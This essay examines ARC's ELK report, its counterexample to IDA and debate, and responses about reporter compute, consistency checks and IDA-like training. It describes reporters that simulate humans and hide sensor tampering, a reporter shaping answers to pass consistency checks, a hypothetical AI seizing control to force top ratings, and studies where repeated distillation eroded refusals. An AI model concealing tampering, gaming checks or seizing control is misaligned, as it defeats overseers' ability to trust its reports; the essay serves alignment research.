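*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* says ARC holds that IDA would require significantly more compute. This slightly overstates ARC's position. Christiano and colleagues wrote that such a gap is plausible, or at least looks plausible, and they described an argument that would undermine it.

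A builder could try to show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can learn. Christiano and colleagues would accept this as a valid move, but they didn't see how a builder would make the case. Whenever the builder asked whether people could learn about some feature of the world by a particular method, the breaker could say "no", and the builder would have to find a contradiction in those answers. The builder would also have to show that people could learn these things efficiently enough for the scheme to be competitive, not just that they could learn them eventually.

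One way to attempt it starts from the fact that gradient descent is ordinary arithmetic. A person with enough helpers can split arithmetic into small steps, so in principle such a team could reproduce any training run. But if each helper used a billion operations to do one multiplication, the team would need about a billion times as much compute as the original run. It could save that compute by running gradient descent on a computer in the usual way. In both cases it would end up with a long list of numbers that forecasts video and that nobody understands. (ARC does consider letting people adopt a model found by a search of this kind, in a proposal called imitative generalization, but that meets a different obstacle.)

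A more promising argument is that the assistants don't have to discover everything from scratch, because the predictor already exists. Following a finished proof usually takes far less work than finding one, and explaining what the predictor knows might likewise take far less work than discovering it. The argument depends on whether that knowledge can be explained at a manageable length. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether it can. They find it plausible that AI systems will think in mostly familiar concepts, but they don't believe anyone knows enough to be confident.

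The builder could also object that the overseer doesn't need to know everything. ARC's counterexample concerns assistants that can pass on all of the AI's knowledge, and much of that knowledge may be irrelevant to the diamond. If the relevant part were small and easy to explain, the overseer could keep up where it mattered. But it is hard to know which part is relevant, because a fact about transistors would seem unrelated to theft until a plan used it.

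These arguments don't rule out the premise, and under the rules of the game the breaker only needs it to be possible. The premise is much weaker as a forecast about real systems, and Christiano and colleagues don't treat it as a reason to abandon IDA. If someone gave them a powerful AI and unrealistically little time to prepare, they would push IDA, debate and recursive reward modeling as far as they could to improve human understanding. They think this may have a good chance of catching many bad reporters, especially when combined with deliberately tricky examples. Where possible, they would also train some of the reporters on data withheld from the predictor, to keep it uncertain about how much the human evaluators could detect.

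## The case for spending enough compute on the reporter

ARC's under-resourced reporter fails because its overseer runs out of compute, so an obvious response is to give the overseer more. Evan R. Murphy argued for this response in *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, a LessWrong post of 4 August 2022. Murphy had expected ARC to find a fatal flaw in IDA and debate, perhaps using game theory, and was surprised that the only counterexample concerned how much compute the two methods might need.

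In Murphy's account, someone trains the main AI, which runs the vault, with an unsafe method and uses IDA only for the reporter. For some reason, they give the reporter too little compute to keep up with the main AI. A well-designed scheme "would insist on using enough compute to have a robust reporter", or it would use IDA to train the main AI itself. Nobody commented on the post, so ARC never answered it there. The closest thing to an answer is what ARC's researchers wrote in their report and in discussions of it.

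Christiano and colleagues agree with much of Murphy's argument. They define their bad reporter by its budget, and their counterexample still holds if enough spending would let the assistants catch up. If the owner spends too little, the reporter misses some thefts, but spending enough may make the scheme far more expensive than an unsafe vault. ARC counts either outcome as a loss for the builder. Murphy grants that cost could matter a great deal to real developers but still ended up more hopeful about IDA.

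A good reason to give the reporter enough compute, even if this makes the vault expensive, is that the owner sees the price in advance and can decide to keep the diamond in a bank instead. If the reporter has too little compute, the owner finds out only after the diamond is gone, if at all. This argument assumes that the owner can tell how much compute is enough.

A robust reporter stays honest even in situations that neither people nor their AI assistants could have labeled correctly. Giving the overseer more compute makes such situations rarer, but it doesn't obviously make the reporter more honest in the ones that remain.

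### Three places to spend it

A reporter trained with IDA uses compute in three places: training the assistants, producing each label, and running the reporter's own network.

Spending compute on training the assistants improves humans' understanding of the world, so the operator can stage thefts like the one that used the transistor effect and label them correctly. ARC's counterexample concerns the compute this training requires.

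Once the assistants exist, they use more compute every time they help the operator plan a theft or check what happened. A larger allowance for each label pays for a more thorough search. Helpers that know of a hundred flaws in the camera's software could check for all of them instead of ten. They would also make fewer mistakes, which is important because every wrong label favors the human simulator. But if the assistants know nothing about an effect, a longer search for the effects they do know won't reveal it. (The distinction isn't sharp. A big enough team of helpers could do new research while preparing a label, and IDA could then distill the findings into the next assistants.)

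The reporter itself may need a larger network or more time on each question. If the predictor keeps track of individual atoms, the number of people in a room is a complicated function of very many variables, and a reporter too small to compute that function can't be a direct translator, however good its labels are. But a bigger network can't make up for what the overseer doesn't understand. Murphy's phrase about giving the reporter enough compute makes most sense if nearly all of the extra compute goes to the assistants' work on the labels.

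ARC has suggested that the reporter's complexity may be limited relative to the predictor's. A direct translator may become arbitrarily complex as predictors grow, but it might always need only about 0.1 percent of the predictor's complexity, for instance. ARC's informal idea of knowledge counts only information that the predictor uses to improve its forecasts. A reporter may therefore need to be little more complex than the part of the predictor that uses this information, plus some allowance for the complexity of the human picture. ARC offered no similar limit for the assistants, which have to acquire the knowledge as well as translate it.

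Good assistants also make the overseers harder to imitate. The simplest bad reporter predicts what the overseers would say. If they have several assistants, each as capable as the main AI, simulating the whole team would take more compute than the main AI has. ARC accepts this, and thinks it makes a bad reporter's job much harder and greatly reduces the range of cases in which the reporter would hide tampering. The counterexample still works because the bad reporter only has to reason within the team's picture of the world, which doesn't require simulating the team.

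### A budget for the vault

During a contest for new ways to train a reporter, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave a rough idea of how much extra compute would be acceptable. (The contest drew 197 proposals, most of which explored approaches ARC had already considered, according to its *ELK prize results*.) ARC hoped that training the reporter might take about a tenth as much compute as training the predictor. Doubling the reporter's compute would then raise the extra from 10 percent to 20 percent, which ARC thought was not too bad. It was much stricter about changes to the predictor's training, which is a problem for Murphy's second option.

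This limit is looser than the 5 percent in the earlier illustration. ARC has never given a number for "a small amount more", so whether a scheme is competitive depends partly on whose limit one uses.

Producing the labels takes compute on top of this. When a reader asked how much compute the helpers would have, ARC replied that it would depend on how much high-quality data the reporter needed. ARC expected the reporter to need a small fraction of the data that the predictor needed, in which case each label could use many times as much compute as the predictor normally spends on an example. ARC had in mind roughly 10 to 100 times as much computation time for the helpers.

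Let f be the number of labels divided by the number of examples used to train the predictor, and let m be the compute used to produce one label divided by the compute the predictor uses on one example. Producing the labels then takes f × m times as much compute as training the predictor. Suppose the predictor trains on a billion examples and the reporter on a million labels, each of which takes 100 times as much compute as an example. Then f is 1/1,000, m is 100, and producing the labels takes a tenth as much compute as training the predictor. If the reporter needed ten million labels of the same quality, producing them would take as much compute as training the predictor.

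ARC's multiple of 10 to 100 shows that it was willing to use a lot of compute on each label. This is feasible only because there are few labels, and the multiple doesn't include the compute needed to train the assistants. Nobody has measured how much compute it would take to train assistants of the kind ARC describes, so the table uses low, middle and high guesses. It sets compute at 1 for the predictor, 0.1 for the reporter and 0.1 for the labels.

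| Training the assistants | Whole scheme | Extra cost compared with the predictor alone | Whole scheme if the reporter's cost doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 70% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 520% | 6.3 |
| 50 | 51.2 | 5,020% | 51.3 |

If the limit on extra compute is 20 percent, all three schemes fail. The reporter and the labels already use the whole allowance, so the assistants would have to add no compute, perhaps because someone had already trained them for another purpose. If the limit were instead a total of twice the predictor's compute, the assistants could use up to 0.8 times the predictor's compute. That is more than the low guess requires, but the middle guess would still be more than six times too high. When the assistants need a lot of compute, doubling the reporter's compute makes almost no difference to the total, so cutting it wouldn't bring the scheme within the limit.

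The owner might split the compute needed for the assistants with other vault owners. If 500 vaults with similar AIs used the same assistants, even the high guess would come to only 0.1 per vault. This works best if the predictors know much the same things. The assistants in ARC's counterexample have to keep up with a particular predictor, and a more powerful predictor next year might know things that the shared assistants never learned.

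A scheme that needs a manageable amount of compute now could need too much as AI systems grow. Suppose the assistants use 0.05 times as much compute as today's predictor, but this ratio doubles each time the predictor's training compute goes up tenfold. After five such increases, the assistants would use 1.6 times as much compute as the predictor, and after ten, about 51 times as much. The opposite trend would help Murphy, since the assistants would use a shrinking share of the total compute. ARC's argument gives no reason to be sure of either trend.

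The need for accuracy could also make the labels more expensive. Christiano and colleagues consider a dataset of a billion labels that must contain no mistakes. They think people might achieve this with enough care and paranoia, but taking that much care with every label might be too expensive. They suggest finding the few labels that most influence whether the reporter behaves like the human simulator, then rechecking or discarding them. This requires some situations in which an honest reporter and a human simulator would disagree, but those situations don't have to be in the training set.

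### How to tell whether it was enough

Murphy's scheme needs a rule for when to stop adding compute to the reporter. Training accuracy can't provide one, because an under-resourced reporter already looks perfect in training. Doubling the reporter's compute might close a serious gap in the overseer's understanding or achieve nothing, and accuracy could be 100 percent before and after in both cases.

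One possible rule is to test the reporter on kinds of tampering held out of its training. Suppose a team with plenty of compute discovers twenty ways to fake the video. A second team that knows about only twelve of them trains the reporter, and the owner tests it on thefts that use the other eight. If the reporter reports that the diamond is missing in all of these thefts, it has gone beyond what its overseer understood. Christiano and colleagues would like to run similar experiments, training reporters on weaker data and testing them against overseers left out of training.

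A reporter that fails this test clearly isn't good enough, but passing is much weaker evidence that a reporter is good enough, because it may have learned to reason in the better-funded team's picture of the world, which includes all twenty methods but not the twenty-first. ARC made a similar point to a reader who suggested training a reporter against a series of evaluators, from a very weak one up to evaluator 100, who is as good as a human. The trainers would punish the reporter whenever it fooled an evaluator, hoping it would learn never to deceive anyone. ARC replied that the reporter might instead learn to answer as evaluator 100 would. It would then do perfectly at every level and still miss whatever evaluator 100 didn't understand. ARC allowed that this training might produce honesty in practice, but was somewhat skeptical.

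A larger test set wouldn't remove the difficulty. If the reporter missed none of 1,000 held-out thefts, the owner could be fairly confident that it would miss fewer than about 0.3 percent of thefts of that kind. But the main AI searches for plans that will win approval, so the miss rate on the test set may be a poor guide to whether the reporter would catch a theft in the plan the AI finds.

Another rule would compare reporters trained with increasing amounts of compute. The owner trains four reporters, with overseers that use 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of compute, and asks all of them about the same 10,000 plans. The owner doesn't need to know the right answers. If the second reporter's answers differ from the first's on 400 plans, the third's differ from the second's on 90, and the fourth's are identical to the third's, it may look as though more compute would make no difference.

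If the reporter's answer changes from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone" as compute increases, that could be a useful warning, because each such change may be a theft that an overseer with less compute couldn't recognize. Answers that stop changing could still be wrong, since discoveries don't have to arrive at a steady rate. If the transistor effect took 20 units of compute to find, the reporters at 4, 8 and 16 could agree perfectly while all of them missed it. Their agreement would be weak evidence because they'd have learned from people and assistants with nearly the same picture of the world.

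Christiano and colleagues recommend a different use of several reporters. They would train a varied group, using different data and training methods, and treat a plan as suspect if any one of them reported tampering. A human simulator reports tampering only when a human would notice it. A reporter that reports tampering in a scene that looks fine to a person is therefore more likely to be drawing on what the predictor knows, and the owner should take its report seriously even when all the others disagree. The argument fails if training rewards reporters for alarming answers or for differing from one another. They think this approach could significantly improve safety, and it takes less compute than it might seem to if the reporters can share the predictor's computation. The approach still offers no stopping rule, because the absence of any report of tampering may only mean that none of the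 reporters translates directly.

### Checking the answers against each other

Consistency checks are more promising because people can apply them without knowing what happened in any particular case. The simplest check compares two plans with nearly identical actions, one where the tampering is obvious on video and one where it is hidden. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the obvious case, it may be describing what a human would see.

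Christiano and colleagues also work through a subtler example. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft, and across a large set of plans the vault has a 1 percent chance of stopping it and a 1 percent chance of faking the video. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2 percent of the time. Some of the plans include an innocent-looking action, which they call X, such as repeatedly reading the same location in memory. The predictor has learned that X helps to corrupt the camera, so when X is present it assigns a probability of 49 percent to tampering and about 50 percent to the diamond looking safe. A human who notices X considers it unimportant and still puts the probability of tampering at only 1 percent.

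Now the owner asks about many plans that include X, and in half of them the predicted video shows a safe diamond. The human simulator reasons as a person would and treats successful protection and tampering as equally likely explanations, so averaged over all the plans, it gives each a probability of 25 percent. It almost never gives both explanations at once, because one is enough to account for the video. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6 percent of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 percent of cases and successful protection in 1 percent, with no such pattern between them.

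The human simulator's answers therefore show a suspicious negative correlation, even though each answer looks reasonable by itself. People can notice this without understanding how X corrupts the camera. An owner could use the correlation to test whether the reporter relies on a poorer picture of the world than the predictor does, which is close to testing whether the overseer had enough compute.

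ARC's breaker responds with a reporter that tries to make its answers look consistent. It starts with the human simulator's answers, works out which correlations would look suspicious, and adjusts its answers to hide them. To do this, it must know where the human's model makes wrong predictions. Running the full predictor many times would reveal this but could take more compute than honest translation. The reporter could use an intermediate model instead. If the human's model has N variables, the intermediate model might have 2N and the predictor a trillion times N, so running the intermediate model many times would take very little compute by comparison.

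A reader objected that a model only twice as large as the human picture would surely miss most of what the predictor knows. The reader argued that if a plan involved physics this intermediate model didn't understand, the reporter would fail to make the right adjustment and the consistency check would catch it. ARC agreed that such a reporter would do slightly worse than a direct translator on consistency, but thought it might make up for this by being faster or simpler. ARC expected the most suspicious correlations to come from the biggest errors in the human picture, which even a modestly better picture would tend to reveal.

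A direct translator may not get a perfect score either, because people are sometimes wrong about which events go together, and an honest report would then look odd to them. Christiano and colleagues consider their argument against consistency checks far from conclusive. A clever enough check might strongly favor direct translation, but they don't have one.

All of these tests are better at showing that the owner has spent too little compute than that the owner has spent enough. Engineers often handle this kind of uncertainty with a safety margin, and a defender of Murphy could recommend spending three times as much as the tests seem to require. That would help if the missing knowledge took only a little more effort to find than what the assistants already knew, but it might do nothing if gradient descent had picked up something that would take ordinary science a hundred times as long to find.

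### Keeping the reporter fast

Extra compute could even do harm if it were spent on letting the reporter run longer. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing a reporter for the time it takes to answer, because answering honestly might be faster. The human simulator has to work through the whole human picture of the world to answer a question, while the direct translator may only have to look up what the predictor has already worked out.

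Training applies the time penalty by minimizing L + λt, where L is the reporter's loss, t is the time it takes to answer, and λ sets how heavily time counts. The human simulator and the direct translator both have zero loss on the training questions, so training selects the faster one. If λ is 0.1, a direct translator that takes 2 steps has a penalty of 0.2, and a human simulator that takes 50 steps has a penalty of 5. Removing the time penalty, or giving every reporter as much time as it needs, would make the two tie again.

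The breaker can reverse the result by making the predictor bigger. Suppose that simulating a person takes a billion steps, and that the direct translator has to examine one in every thousand of the predictor's variables, at one step each. With a hundred billion variables, the direct translator needs 100 million steps, a tenth as many as the simulator. If the predictor grows to ten trillion variables, the direct translator needs ten billion steps and takes ten times as long as the simulator. The penalty then favors the human simulator, whose work depends only on the human picture.

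Christiano and colleagues give a more precise version using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbors are alive. The predictor models every cell, but the imaginary humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and think in terms of objects that stay still, flicker or move across the grid. To determine whether an object is present, the direct translator has to match every cell in the object's pattern, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The human simulator uses the coarser counts, and its work grows more slowly, so it needs less compute for large enough objects. It may also be simpler to describe, in which case a penalty on the reporter's complexity would have the same weakness.

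The direct translator has one advantage that might grow with the predictor. The bad reporter in the later rounds of the game starts from the video and reasons as well as it can, and on hard questions more computation may always improve its answers. The direct translator can instead reuse the extensive computation the predictor has already done on the same situation.

The breaker answers that the training questions may not be hard enough for this to matter. Perfect reasoning about everything is impossible in practice (nobody can decrypt a message just by looking at the scrambled text), but the human simulator only has to do well on the questions in training. A question as hard as breaking a code might also defeat the direct translator, and so give neither an advantage. Christiano and colleagues are much more hopeful here than in the earlier rounds, because they can't rule out a cleverly designed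 dataset on which direct translation saves enough time to win.

They also tried counting the predictor's computation against the reporter. Suppose a robber hides the theft from the camera with a screen that rips much later. An honest reporter can say that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the video will show the theft. Penalizing the reporter for every step of the predictor's work that it relies on should therefore favor honesty.

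The counterexample is a more careful robber, who first makes the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens, then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the robber controls the camera, the predictor may not yet have determined whether the theft will happen, but it's already certain that the human won't believe there was one. A reporter trained to stop as early as possible could save time by reporting what the human will believe, and answer "the diamond is safe" at that point.

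All this suggests carrying out Murphy's proposal with plenty of compute for the assistants and the labels but a tight limit on how long the reporter can run. The two measures could support each other, since better assistants could devise harder training questions, and harder questions would make it more useful for a reporter to reuse the predictor's work. ARC guessed that a limit on running time wouldn't be enough by itself but might work alongside imitative generalization if the builder had a scalable way to produce more complex data. Christiano and colleagues would count it as progress even if the fastest reporter used direct translation as only one of its methods, because the builder could then try to separate the honest part from the rest.

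## The case for training the main AI with IDA instead

The vault needs a reporter only because its predictor learns things that nobody taught it. Murphy also suggested doing without such a predictor and training the main AI itself with IDA. Murphy sketched the idea using debate, in which AI systems would argue about a proposed sequence of actions and a human judge would decide. With IDA, a person and a team of assistants would choose the actions, and a new model would learn to make the same choices in a single call.

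Christiano and colleagues agree that an owner could avoid the risk by not using AI that selects incomprehensible plans for their predicted consequences. But they worry that selecting plans this way may be very effective, which would give someone a strong incentive to build such a system and perhaps deploy it despite the danger. The strength of that incentive depends largely on how good a vault people could build without such a system.

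### One decision in the vault

Suppose two robbers start cutting through the outer door at night. The original system might search through a million sequences of actuator commands and pick a sequence of 400 commands, most of which mean nothing to anyone.

In the direct design, a person decides what the vault should do, with help from assistants. The person asks what the sensors show, how long the door will hold, what the vault could do in that time, and how each response would affect the diamond and the cameras. The assistants break these questions into smaller ones. One compares the cutting tool with the thickness of the steel, while another lists every device on the same circuit as the camera. The simplest plan they find is to lock the inner door and call the police, which they expect to work 85 percent of the time. They also find a plan that first fills the corridor between the two doors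 with fog, which they expect to work 92 percent of the time. Explaining this plan fully takes forty steps, any of which the person can check.

The person picks the fog, and the sensor readings and the choice become one training example. After thousands of simulated and staged break-ins, the owner trains a model to make the choice directly from the readings. This model runs the vault, because a forty-step discussion would take too long during a real robbery. In the next round, copies of the model help people plan against harder attacks.

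Nobody on the team proposes the 400-command sequence, because they have no reason to think it would work. It might have stopped 99 percent of robbers, in which case the owner has given up 7 points of protection. Or it might have frozen the camera's picture while the robbers left with the diamond. The owner doesn't have to find out which, because the vault uses only plans that the team could explain.

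### How the two designs differ

In the reporter design, the predictor learns from recorded video, so it can pick up any regularity in the world that affects the recordings. The main AI in the direct design learns from people's choices instead, so it should pick up only what those people and their assistants had worked out. Most of the other differences between the designs follow from this one.

| | IDA trains the reporter | IDA trains the main AI |
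|---|---|---|
| What the main AI learns from | Recorded video, plus people's ratings of forecasts | The choices of people with assistants |
| What the overseer must understand | Whatever the predictor knows that bears on the diamond | The plans it recommends |
| Where hidden knowledge can arise | In the predictor, as a normal result of training | In the model the owner starts from, in opaque tools, or during distillation |
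| What takes compute in training | The predictor, the assistants and the reporter's labels | The assistants and labels for the main AI's whole job |
| What takes compute in use | The original system plus a small reporter | One model of ordinary size |
| Ability | The original system's, except for plans the reporter rejects | What assisted people can work out, with some loss in distillation |
| Typical failure | The reporter answers that the diamond is safe after a theft | The vault has no effective response to an unfamiliar attack |

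An owner is more likely to notice the direct design's typical failure. If nobody on the team anticipated an attack, the vault will probably do something useless and the camera will show the robbers leaving. The owner loses the diamond but learns that the vault needs improvement. The robbers might still fool the camera by themselves, but the vault's AI won't have searched for ways to help them.

Running short of compute also does less harm, because the direct design has no separate predictor for the overseer to keep up with. An owner who can pay for only five rounds gets a less capable vault than one who can pay for ten, but the team should still be able to explain its plans.

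It is harder to say which design takes more compute to train. The direct design avoids training a predictor, but it may need far more labels than the reporter would. ARC could allow up to 100 times the predictor's usual compute for each label because it expected the reporter to need relatively few. If the main AI had to learn its whole job from labels that each took that much compute, and needed as many examples as the predictor did, producing them would take 100 times as much compute as training the predictor. The labels in the 2018 experiments took much less compute, but the tasks were also much simpler.

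The owner could instead start from a model that had already learned about the world from large amounts of raw data. That model might need only one label for every thousand of the predictor's examples, and the labels would then take about a tenth of the predictor's compute. But the model would have gained its knowledge through gradient descent, and nobody would know everything it had learned, so the owner would again have something much like the predictor.

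### What the main AI would lose in ability

Adding a reporter to a finished predictor reduces the vault's abilities only slightly, because it doesn't change the predictor's forecasts. A main AI trained on people's choices, by contrast, has to match the unaligned benchmark without learning from the same data.

ARC objected even to a much milder change proposed by a reader, in which the predictor would still learn from video but get a bonus for representing the world in concepts that people would recognize if they examined its network. ARC replied that the best predictor might be one that nobody could understand. Forcing it to use human concepts could make its forecasts worse, and its owner would then lose out to someone who hadn't imposed that constraint. ARC allowed that the idea might work in practice if the loss was small and people coordinated to avoid the more dangerous approach, but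 it wasn't looking for a solution that depended on those conditions.

ARC saw only one way to argue that the idea could be competitive in the worst case, which was to show that every incomprehensible model has a comprehensible counterpart that performs equally well and is about as complex. This is a very strong condition, and the direct design would have to meet a similar one to satisfy ARC.

Another reader asked for an example of a strategy that solves ELK but loses too much ability. ARC replied that if the loss didn't matter, the obvious strategy would be to train the model to predict people's predictions instead of reality. People could still use science, debate and other methods to improve the predictions that the model learned from.

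The camera's memory shows why this would be safer. Suppose a pattern of commands freezes the picture, and neither the people nor their assistants know this. A predictor trained on real video learns that the diamond stays in view after these commands, so a search for good-looking videos tends to select them. A model trained on people's forecasts predicts that the commands will do nothing and that the camera will show the robber walking out with the diamond, so the search rejects them. The forecast is wrong, but the error keeps the search from selecting for a trick that nobody understands.

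The same ignorance also means that if another strange pattern of commands would jam the robber's drill, the vault can't use it. This loss may be small for a vault, since people have long built good safes on principles they understand. It could be much larger in a field like protein folding, if ARC is right that the best models there may work in ways nobody can explain.

*Didactic to Constructive*, a 2026 paper on training language models to reason, reports a related loss, a severe drop in a model's reasoning performance after direct training on solutions written by human experts. This is probably because experts write for human readers, so they leave out small steps that a person can fill in but a model needs, and they rarely show wrong turns or corrections. IDA might avoid part of this problem, because splitting a question into subquestions spells out many of the missing steps. Still, the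 result suggests that an explanation people find clear can be poor training data.

The loss of ability would matter less if the direct design only had to do a limited job. Christiano and colleagues describe people optimistic about alignment who hope that developers can train only weaker AIs, on tasks broken into pieces that people can understand, and use these AIs to reach a more stable situation, for instance by having them solve alignment. An AI for this purpose would have to be good at research, but it wouldn't have to match every opaque system at everything. ARC would prefer not to rely on this hope, especially if AI progress is fast or the response to it is uncoordinated.

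### How hidden knowledge can return

Under ARC's own longer-term plan, assisted people would also do the main AI's job, but the plan would still need a reporter. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the plan with Cakey, an imaginary AI that becomes extremely intelligent by training to bake delicious cakes. People score each cake from 1 to 10. Cakey eventually stages a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever.

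To avoid this, they would like to get Cakey's skills without training Cakey. They would search for instructions that let a person with AI assistants bake equally good cakes, and then have people use the same knowledge for better purposes. But the most helpful instruction might be to run a physics simulation that nobody understands. People would then need a solution to ELK to learn facts they care about from the simulation, such as whether anyone in it is alive.

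The vault's assistants could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If one of them estimates the strength of the door with an opaque network trained on thousands of measurements, the team's plan depends on something none of them can explain. This may be harmless when the question is about steel, which the owner can test, but it is more dangerous when the question is whether the camera feed is accurate. Christiano and colleagues hope that work on ELK will help show when it is unsafe to train a system end to end on a subtask.

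Distillation can create hidden knowledge even if every assistant is transparent. Suppose the team usually makes good choices, but a certain kind of electrical noise makes it mistake a burglary for routine maintenance. A network that learns to reproduce the team's choices will do best if it detects the noise and copies the mistake. It may then represent both that a burglary is under way and that the team will miss it. This counts as knowledge under ARC's informal test, because the network uses the information to lower its loss.

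A distilled model of this kind resembles the human simulator, since it outputs what the team would conclude. ARC fears this behavior in a reporter, but it is the intended behavior in the direct design, and it does limited damage as long as the model only copies plans. If the owner instead uses reinforcement learning to reward whatever plans the team scores highly, the model can be rewarded for finding plans that exploit the team's mistakes.

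*Is ELK enough?*, a post about whether an honest reporter would be sufficient, led to a discussion of planners that have information the predictor lacks. One commenter thought that a planner trained separately from the predictor looked "so obviously doomed" in the worst case. Such a planner would have information about how and why it chose a sequence of actions, while the predictor would receive only the sequence. The commenter compared this with plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished text. Another participant asked why the planner would be under any pressure to deceive if it simply chose a plan that an honest reporter had approved. The first commenter replied that something still had to produce the plans, and that it might have information about them that the predictor lacked.

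The commenter preferred one large network with three small heads, for prediction, planning and reporting. Nearly all the relevant knowledge would be in the shared part, where the reporter could reach it. One could also feed the planner's internal activity into the reporter. After this exchange, the post's author thought the argument applied mainly when people had no access to the planner.

The post itself raises a different difficulty. A predictor that predicts it will stay inside a simulation might save computation by reusing its diamond variable to track the simulated diamond. An honest translation of that variable would then describe the wrong diamond. Asking whether anyone has tampered with the sensors should still get a correct answer, because the shortcut is useful only if the predictor has predicted that it won't leave the simulation.

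An owner who used the direct design could add a reporter to the distilled model as a precaution. The reporter might have an easier job than the one in ARC's example, because the people labeling its answers would have assistants about as capable as the previous round's model. The labelers would only need to understand what the latest round of distillation had added. The advantage would be much smaller if the first model already contained a great deal that nobody understood.

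### Training that already resembles IDA

Current language models give some idea of how the direct design might work, because developers often train a model on the results of its own longer reasoning. The model works on a problem at length or makes several attempts, and developers then train it to reach the better answer more directly. If we think of a language model as a rough simulation of a person, this is a little like letting the person think for longer and then distilling the conclusion.

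Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) uses the name IDA for this kind of training. The company released five models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, built from existing Llama and Qwen models. It amplified them with methods similar to step-by-step reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses, then trained them on the improved results and repeated the process. It kept the reasoning fairly short, partly because short reasoning is easier to distill.

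Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the method to models with up to 671 billion parameters. The company spent less than $3.5 million on all eight models from the two releases, including data and more than a thousand training experiments. It trained the largest model with feedback on the reasoning as well as the final answer, to discourage the reasoning from wandering. That model's reasoning was 60 percent shorter than that of a DeepSeek R1 model with similar performance. *Introducing Cogito v2.1* also credits feedback on reasoning steps for the shorter reasoning. These results support the idea that distillation can turn slow thinking into faster answers at a manageable cost.

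Deep Cogito's models are much weaker evidence about IDA as an alignment method. The company doesn't describe a person in charge of the amplification. It said it wanted a training signal that isn't limited by the overseer's intelligence, whereas Christiano's version tries to make the overseer more capable. Deep Cogito acknowledges that systems much smarter than people will need reliable supervision. Outsiders can't easily check what its training involved, since the European Open Source AI Index found no training code, no data for the finished model and no peer-reviewed paper for version 2.1.

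*SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline that is further from the original IDA. A DeepSeek model worked through tasks in simulated computer environments, producing 5 million records for a smaller model to learn from. The DeepSeek model also criticized failed attempts so that the smaller model could learn to correct them. The teacher is just a bigger model, and the method doesn't require anyone to understand how it knows what to do.

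Repeating distillation doesn't improve a model by itself. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) analyzes a model that samples its own answers and trains on all of them. The model's parameters form a martingale, so their expected value after a training step equals their value before it. The parameters can still drift randomly, but any reliable gain has to come from amplification or from choosing which answers to keep.

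*Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) gives a simple condition for gains from revising answers. Let p be the share of first attempts that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes, and b the share of correct answers that it breaks. Training on revised answers improves the first attempt only if

f(1 − p) > bp.

Suppose the model's first attempt is right 60 percent of the time (p), and revision fixes 30 percent of wrong answers (f) and breaks 10 percent of right ones (b). In every hundred answers, revision fixes 12 and breaks 6, so accuracy rises to 66 percent. Another round at the same rates raises it to 69.6 percent, but accuracy can never pass f/(f + b), or 75 percent. If distillation is perfect, the model's first attempt after n rounds of training is as accurate as the original model's attempt n + 1. Training saves the time of the extra attempts, but in this version it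 doesn't raise accuracy beyond what repeated revision could reach.

The same arithmetic applies to honesty. If each round made 1 percent of the remaining honest answers dishonest and corrected none, a model that started out fully honest would be honest only about 61 percent of the time after fifty rounds. A team checking any single round might easily miss a change that small.

Many current methods get their gains from an automatic check. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a model trained only on the programs it wrote that passed a strict test of whether they launched cleanly. After three rounds, its pass rate on unfamiliar kinds of task had risen from 8.8 to 42.2 percent. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes models that learned from valid plans produced by earlier models, using solutions to simple problems as building blocks for harder ones. Choosing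 which plans to keep acts as a hidden reward, which could conflict with the model's safety training. The vault has no automatic check for whether the diamond is really there.

### The missing safety conditions

The methods above drop most of the conditions that IDA's safety argument depends on. They start from large pretrained models whose knowledge nobody fully understands, not from a simple model that a person trusts. They replace the person with an automatic check, a larger model or more of the model's own reasoning. They mostly measure whether answers improve, not whether each round preserves alignment.

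Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that alignment can get much worse over repeated distillation even when the training looks harmless. They used one model as both teacher and student. The teacher saw a short extra cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and the student learned to give the teacher's response without seeing the cue. The updated student then became the next teacher. They trained on twenty harmful requests, all of which the original model had refused or answered safely. At the start, the two cues either reduced the model's willingness to help with harmful requests or left it unchanged.

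On a separate set of 440 harmful requests, one of the models, Qwen3 14B, complied with 31 percent before training and up to 97 percent afterwards. Another, Phi-4 14B, went from 26 to 94 percent. The same training with the cue "Do not help with my request" didn't make the models less safe. In a more realistic version, a simulated user praised Qwen's refusals, and its compliance still rose to as much as 64 percent. The fixed-cue models did as well as before on mathematics and following instructions, so ordinary tests of ability wouldn't have revealed the change. The problem was worse in larger models.

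Harmless training requests didn't guarantee safety either. Randomly generated ones caused no misalignment, but when Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an algorithm to select the most damaging ones, Qwen's compliance reached 83 percent. They reported each model at the stage of training where it was most misaligned, so these figures are worst cases. The experiments also differ from IDA because a cue like "Excellent" doesn't help the teacher answer the question, and no person supervises its answers. They still show that repeated distillation can be unsafe even if the first teacher and the first answers are safe.

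Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found more reassuring results in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstition and misalignment, then trained each new model on text from the one before. The traits mostly stayed the same or faded. In 270 runs with free-form documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12, and growth usually made the text less coherent.

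The results may differ because Roe and colleagues restarted from the same initial model in each cycle, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept updating a single model. When Roe and colleagues continued from the previous model and trained it to prefer its own recent answers, traits could grow reliably. With restarts, the growth mostly disappeared. The two groups also used different training methods, so restarting may not be the whole explanation.

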